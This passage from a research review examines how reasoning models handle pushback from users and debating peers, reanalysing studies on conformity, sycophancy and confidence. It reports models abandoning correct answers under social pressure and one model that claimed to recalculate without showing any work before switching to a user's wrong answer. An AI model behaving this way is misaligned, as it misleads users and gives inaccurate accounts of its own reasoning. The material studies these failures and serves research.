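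The researchers tested this on larger models from 2025 without training them. In the hardest setting, one of four peers was always right and the other three argued for planted errors. On GPQA questions, GPT-5.2 was right 87.5% of the time alone, 92.5% when it saw the peers' answers without a history, and 97.5% with the two-stage method. Gemini 3 Pro went from 90% to 100%, a gain of four questions on a 40-question test. In this setting, a model could score 100% by identifying the peer that was always right and copying it. With ordinary peers, none of them always right, these two models improved only slightly and sometimes did worse.

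Unlike rapport, a peer's track record is evidence, but only if the model can tell which earlier answers were correct and the peer stays as reliable as it was. Relying on that record also makes the model easier to mislead through that peer. When the researchers reversed the peers' reliability on the last question, Gemini 3 Flash lost more than 40 points with the two-stage method.

*Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) instead changes what peers send one another. Each agent writes advice about a particular peer's reasoning rather than sending everyone the same answer. If the advice identifies a faulty step, the peer can check that step, which gives it better evidence than another vote would. The method still depends on some agent detecting the error, because an adviser that shares the peer's mistake can't point it out. Anonymised debate only stops a model from giving extra weight to an answer because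 of who wrote it, so it adds no evidence of this kind.

Hussain and Nielbo expect that a search or a tool call would raise both resistance and receptivity, even on recall questions, because the result doesn't depend on what the model remembers or can derive. They have not tested this. A test would need a control in which the model uses the tool without seeing any peers, since an agent that can look up the answer may not need a debate.

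## How reasoning models respond to disagreement

Telling ordinary models to work out an answer first helped them on questions whose answers they could derive, and it roughly halved conformity in *LLMs Trust Their Own*. Reasoning models don't need this instruction because their developers have trained them to reason at length before they answer. That training may also change how a model responds to disagreement, separately from the effect of its reasoning on any one question.

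Long reasoning could give a model a good reason to keep its answer when its peers disagree. Its derivation is evidence that doesn't come from the peers, and if it can repeat the derivation, it can check which side made the mistake. It should then keep more right answers and also accept more corrections, because the check can expose its own errors as well as its peers'.

But long reasoning could also make a model more confident without making it more accurate. Each step the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so an answer may look well supported by the end even if an early step was wrong. Such a model would also keep more right answers when challenged, but it would keep wrong ones just as firmly, and its confidence would be a poor guide to its accuracy. Both accounts predict high resistance, so a test that only challenges right answers can't distinguish them.

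### Eight messages from a doubting user

The largest test of reasoning models under pressure, *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026), relied on a scripted user. It gave 700 four-option questions to nine reasoning models from 2025 and, for comparison, to GPT-4o, an ordinary model. Whenever a model answered correctly, the user replied with eight messages, one at a time and in random order, and the model answered again after each.

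In these messages, the user disagreed, asked whether the model was sure, suggested a particular wrong answer, complained of feeling misled, insulted the answer, claimed to be an expert, said most people disagreed, and agreed with a wrong answer as if the model had given it.

| Model | Right at first | Right during pushback, average | Right answers that went wrong at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
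| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.7% | 98.5% | 5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.6% | 98.9% | 6% |
| Grok-3 | 85.3% | 97.7% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.3% | 96.3% | 13% |
| Grok-4.1 | 92.4% | 97.1% | 14% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 91.4% | 96.5% | 16% |
| Qwen-3 | 89.9% | 95.0% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.9% | 89.9% | 40% |
| Claude-4.5 | 94.9% | 86.3% | 52% |
| GPT-4o (ordinary) | 78.1% | 91.3% | not reported |

Seven of the nine reasoning models kept their correct answers more often than GPT-4o did on average. Li and colleagues count eight because DeepSeek-R1 scores slightly better than GPT-4o on their measure, which gives the earliest messages the most weight. Claude-4.5 abandoned the most correct answers, although it also started with the most. Training a model to reason therefore doesn't reliably make it keep its correct answers when others disagree.

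The comparison also doesn't show that reasoning made the other models steadier. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and differs from the newer models in much more than its lack of reasoning, and Li and colleagues didn't run any of the nine with reasoning turned off. They also didn't test a neutral follow-up message, so some of the flips may come from instability rather than disagreement. That matters little for GPT-5.1, which almost never flipped, but it could matter a great deal for Claude-4.5.

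Several models were more accurate after pushback than before it (98.9% against 82.6% for GPT-5.1), which the paper takes as a sign that they used the extra turns to recover from errors. But the models received pushback only after right answers, so accuracy after pushback starts from 100% and can't be compared with the earlier figure.

Most of the flips were temporary. The most common pattern in every model was to give a wrong answer at least twice and then return to the right one, as Claude-4.5 did on 173 of the 347 questions where it flipped. A debate that stops after one or two rounds could end while such a model is still giving the wrong answer.

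### What set off the flips

Li and colleagues also sorted the flips into five failure modes. Self-doubt (338 cases) covers flips after a bare question or disagreement, and social conformity (337) covers flips after claimed expertise, an appeal to what most people think, or false agreement. Flips after a reproach or an insult are classed as emotional susceptibility (278), and those after a suggested wrong answer as suggestion hijacking (155). Reasoning fatigue (239) covers cases in which a model kept switching between right and wrong answers.

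They report that self-doubt and social conformity account for half of all failures, but their total counts the fatigue cases twice, since these already appear under another mode. The first four modes add up to 1,108, exactly the number of questions on which a model flipped, and self-doubt and social conformity make up 61% of these. Those two modes cover five of the eight messages, so their share would have been about 63% if all eight messages had worked equally well.

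The evidence for fatigue is circular. Claude-4.5 had 94 fatigue cases and 94 sequences in which it kept switching answers, and the paper treats this match as confirmation that switching reflects fatigue. The two numbers are equal for all nine models, so they apparently count the same cases.

The three messages that appealed to other people were no more effective than the rest. They made up 38% of the pushback and produced 30% of the flips. Claude-4.5 was unusually sensitive to hearing that most people disagreed, while the GPT models largely ignored it. Grok-4.1 was most vulnerable to a concrete wrong answer, which triggered nearly half of its flips. Of all the messages, a concrete wrong answer is closest to what a peer sends in a debate.

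### Confidence drawn from long reasoning

A model that could reliably measure its own confidence could keep its answer when confidence is high and change it when confidence is low. Some of the same researchers had earlier used this idea in Confidence-Aware Response Generation, a method that writes a confidence score beside each of the model's previous answers in the conversation. The method had helped ordinary models stay accurate under pushback, but it didn't help the reasoning models.

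Li and colleagues blame overconfidence. The confidence scores averaged 93.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, and barely tracked correctness (a correlation of 0.07). A randomly chosen right answer had a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one only 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They suggest that a model becomes highly confident by writing a long justification. This is the second prediction, but their evidence for it has several weaknesses.

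One is the formula. Each reply ended with the words "The correct answer:" and a letter, and the score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of these five tokens:

$$\text{confidence} = \big(p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4\, p_{\text{letter}}\big)^{1/5}.$$

The first four tokens are the same in every reply. If the model is certain to write them, a letter with a probability of 50% still gets a score of $0.5^{1/5}$, or 87%. By the same calculation, the average score of 93.5% corresponds to a probability of about 71% for the letter, and the lowest score, 75%, corresponds to 24%. Much of the apparent overconfidence may therefore come from including the first four tokens in the average.

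The formula doesn't explain why the scores ranked answers so poorly, but the analysis seems to cover only questions that GPT-5.1 had first answered correctly. GPT-5.1 kept nearly all of those answers, so there were few errors for any score to predict.

GPT-5.1 was right 98.5% of the time with no scores in the conversation, 98.3% with real scores and 98.9% with scores drawn at random between 0.5 and 1. Li and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy with random scores to those scores also protecting weakly held answers. Chance is a simpler explanation, because GPT-5.1 also got 98.9% with no scores in their main experiment.

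Comparing one model's confidence and accuracy with and without long reasoning would test the second prediction, but this experiment doesn't include that comparison. Ordinary models can be badly overconfident too, as Hao and colleagues found with GPT-4o.

### Five copies of a thinking model

Bertalanič and Fortuna tested whether a reasoning model would resist its peers in actual debate better than Qwen2.5-7B, a model without a thinking mode. They ran up to five copies of Qwen3-8B on the 724 MMLU-Hard questions in thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. The table gives the results for five copies.

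| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B, thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one copy | 55.6% | 87.2% |
| Pairs that agree at first | about 96% | about 91% |
| Pairs that agree after self-correction | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| Pairs that agree after debate | 91.1% | 98.3% |
| Effective team size after debate | 1.12 | 1.02 |

The thinking copies agreed less often than the ordinary ones at the start and more often at the end. Bertalanič and Fortuna conclude that stronger reasoning amplifies conformity. Peers certainly had an effect, since 8% of the thinking pairs still disagreed after self-correction but only 1.7% did after debate. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 12.1% and 8.9%.

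Some of the agreement may have been on right answers, but two copies can't both be right more often than one of them is. If debate didn't change accuracy, the thinking pairs agreed on a wrong answer on at least 11% of questions (98.3% agreement minus 87.2% accuracy), compared with at least 35% for Qwen2.5-7B. If debate made the thinking copies more accurate, the 11% minimum could be lower. The comparison includes only the accuracy of a single copy, so it doesn't show whether the copies were conforming or correcting one another.

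Under a Bayesian calculation, a model should also yield more readily to a consensus when its peers are more accurate. Suppose that a model and its peers are each right 87% of the time on four-option questions, with independent errors spread evenly across the wrong options. If one peer disagrees, each of the two answers has about a 48% chance of being right. If two peers agree on a different answer, the model's own answer has only about a 5% chance of being right, compared with 12% when everyone is right 70% of the time. When the peers are copies of the model, better reasoning makes them all more reliable, so it gives the model no extra reason to prefer its own answer. However, copies share errors, so the calculation overstates how readily the model should yield.

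The experiment also compares two different models, so thinking is only one possible cause of the difference. The obvious control would be Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off. The prompt asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer before giving a short explanation, which left it no room to reason first and probably accounts for some of the 32-point gap in accuracy.

### Recomputing or giving in

Huang and Zhang (2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with the user, by challenging both right and wrong answers in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*. They tested eleven models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Each test replayed a question and an earlier answer, added one line from a user who disagreed, and asked for a final answer. A control left the line out.

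Nine of the models ran with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum, so their results show what happens when an ordinary reply does or doesn't contain a calculation. They don't describe trained reasoning.

The questions with right answers came from a small program with two counters. In one version, $x$ starts at 60 and $y$ at 10. Each round adds $y$ to $x$ if $x$ is even and subtracts it if $x$ is odd, with $x$ wrapping around at 139. The round then raises $y$ by one, resetting it to 6 once it passes 22. The model has to determine whether $x$ is above or below a threshold after a given number of rounds, such as 54. The questions don't depend on recall, and anyone can check the answer by following the rounds.

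Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded to disagreement by checking its answer. Without a challenge from the user, 15% of its replies contained visible calculation. Under four of the six polite challenges, 70% to 91% did, and 85% to 94% of those replies reached the right answer. A user's claim to be fairly confident of the opposite answer made Sonnet 4.6 abandon its wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than its right ones. The gap was 65 points when the user only expressed doubt about the answer.

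Claude Haiku 4.5 did the reverse with the fairly confident user, giving up right answers about 16 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Of its replies that showed no calculation, 98% switched to the user's side. In one example, the true value was 87 and the threshold was 93.5. Haiku 4.5 had correctly answered "smaller", although it had calculated the value as 93. When the user disagreed, it said it would recalculate, but it showed no new calculation, reported 94 and changed its answer to "larger".

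Both models changed many answers under pressure, so their flip rates alone would make them look alike. Sonnet 4.6 fits the first prediction without using its reasoning mode. However, its checking depended on the user's tone. When the user claimed to be certain, only 43% of its replies showed any calculation, though its changes were still mostly toward the correct answer.

### Derivations that protect errors

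Huang and Zhang then wrote Sonnet 4.6's earlier answer themselves. Pressure made the model abandon right answers 4 to 6 points more often than in the control when the earlier answer included a complete, correct derivation, and 17 to 32 points more often when it gave only the value and the verdict.

A derivation also protected a wrong answer when it contained one planted mistake that led to that answer. Compared with a wrong answer given without a derivation, Sonnet 4.6 corrected such an answer 29 percentage points less often when the user doubted it and 41 points less often when the user asked "Are you sure?" Filler text claiming that the work had been checked gave a third to three quarters of the protection of a correct derivation. So a derivation protects an answer partly by making it look worked out.

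Whether the derivation was correct still made a large difference. Sonnet 4.6 corrected the faulty derivation in 57% and 38% of replies to the two challenges, and abandoned the correct one in only 6% and 4%. In 39% of the sampled replies to a faulty derivation, the model pointed to the bad round or gave that round's true value, and all of those replies ended with the right answer. The protection for wrong answers replicated on six new versions of the program, but the protection for right answers was too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

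In a debate, showing an agent its own earlier reasoning makes it less likely to change its answer, whether or not the reasoning is sound. Mistakes do less lasting damage if the agent can find them by rereading its steps.

GPT-6 Astra is the best example of trained reasoning in Huang and Zhang's study, because its reasoning can't be turned off and each replay included the hidden reasoning behind its earlier answer. They tested it only on 240 short moral scenarios without agreed right answers. When they replayed the first answer Astra had given on its usual side of each question, it changed that answer in two of 24,000 replies. Claude Opus 5, with reasoning off, was also unmoved by a fairly confident user, so reasoning isn't necessary for that kind of steadiness.

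A small follow-up removed Astra's earlier reasoning on the six scenarios where it was least sure. Astra then changed its answer in 8 of 360 replies, compared with none when the reasoning was present. All eight changes came from three scenarios, which are too few to establish an effect.

### From users to peers

Pushback from users and disagreement from peers both reach a model as text in its prompt. But the user in these experiments never gives a reason, while a debating peer usually does. Plausible arguments swayed models more than bare answers did, so tests with one-line challenges probably understate how much a persuasive peer can sway a model.

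Models also respond differently to different kinds of challenge, which a single score does not show. Huang and Zhang found almost no relationship between how readily a model gave way to a user with an opposite opinion and how readily it gave way to a user who only questioned the answer. Across ten models on the moral scenarios, the average rank correlation between the two was −0.01. Asking for a yes or no instead of a free reply raised it to between 0.34 and 0.65, depending on the calculation. A user who was fairly confident of the opposite view moved GPT-5 mini by 38 points, while a user who merely doubted the answer moved it by 5. Peers in a debate put forward their own answers, so the tests with an opposite opinion are the better guide to how models behave there.

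Reasoning can protect a model from its peers only if it happens before the model has settled on an answer. To examine the timing, Batra and colleagues took replies from their live debates in which an agent changed its answer, and made the agent choose right after reading its peers' messages, before it wrote any reasoning. With Qwen3.5-9B, this early choice matched the agent's eventual answer in 65% of cases, compared with 22% when the agent reconsidered without peers. The gaps were smaller for Gemma-4-E4B (49% against 13%) and Llama-3.1-8B (52% against 35%).

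When an agent kept its answer, the forced choice matched it 97% to 99% of the time, so reasoning did not often restore an answer that the peers had already displaced. In these small models, much of the reasoning after a peer's message justifies a choice that the message has already settled. Nobody has run the same test on a frontier reasoning model, which may write far more before it responds and so have more chance to change its answer.

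Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, tested how models respond to disagreement from a group instead of a user. One agent judged a moral dilemma on a seven-point scale, read arguments from three peers, and judged it again. The peers were copies of the same model instructed to defend particular positions, and between zero and three of them opposed the first agent. The seven models in this test ranged from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max. The more capable ones held their position when two peers opposed them and one supported them, but gave way when all three opposed them. One model became surer of its view when a single peer sided with it against the other two. This resembles what Asch saw in people and differs from the vote counting of the small models in *LLMs Trust Their Own*.

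Wang and Koch's design provides little evidence about long reasoning, because they read each judgment from the probabilities of the first digit the model would write. The judgments also have no right answers, so deferring to three peers may be reasonable.

In a companion experiment by Wang and Koch, models given a single argument moved toward views close to their own and mostly resisted distant ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never adopted a position four or more steps from its own in 157 trials. Three of four models did not show this pattern on 17 factual questions, so it may not apply to exam-style debates.

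Some live debates have included reasoning models. Wu and colleagues, for example, had gpt-5-mini, set to medium reasoning effort, debate logic puzzles with other models. It was among the better models at leaving a wrong majority, but its explanations were less useful to its teammates. On the eight-character puzzles, teammates ended with the right answer in 80% of cases after reading its reasoning, compared with 93% after reading that of gpt-4.1-mini, a weaker model. Wu and colleagues think weaker agents can't recognize good reasoning, but the gap could also come from differences in the mistakes each team started with.

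There is less evidence on 2026 frontier models. Qian's GPT-5.6 debates used questions with no right answers, and Shehata and Li tested GPT-5.4 without live peers. No published study seems to have tested 2026 frontier models in live debate on questions with known answers, so it is unknown how often they make harmful flips in that setting.

Cost may be one obstacle to such a test. Bertalanič and Fortuna estimate that three rounds among 30 agents cost about $1.35 per problem with a frontier reasoning model, over a thousand times as much as with a small model run locally. The test would also need very hard questions, because copies of an accurate model seldom disagree. Even the copies of Qwen3-8B gave matching first answers about nine times in ten.
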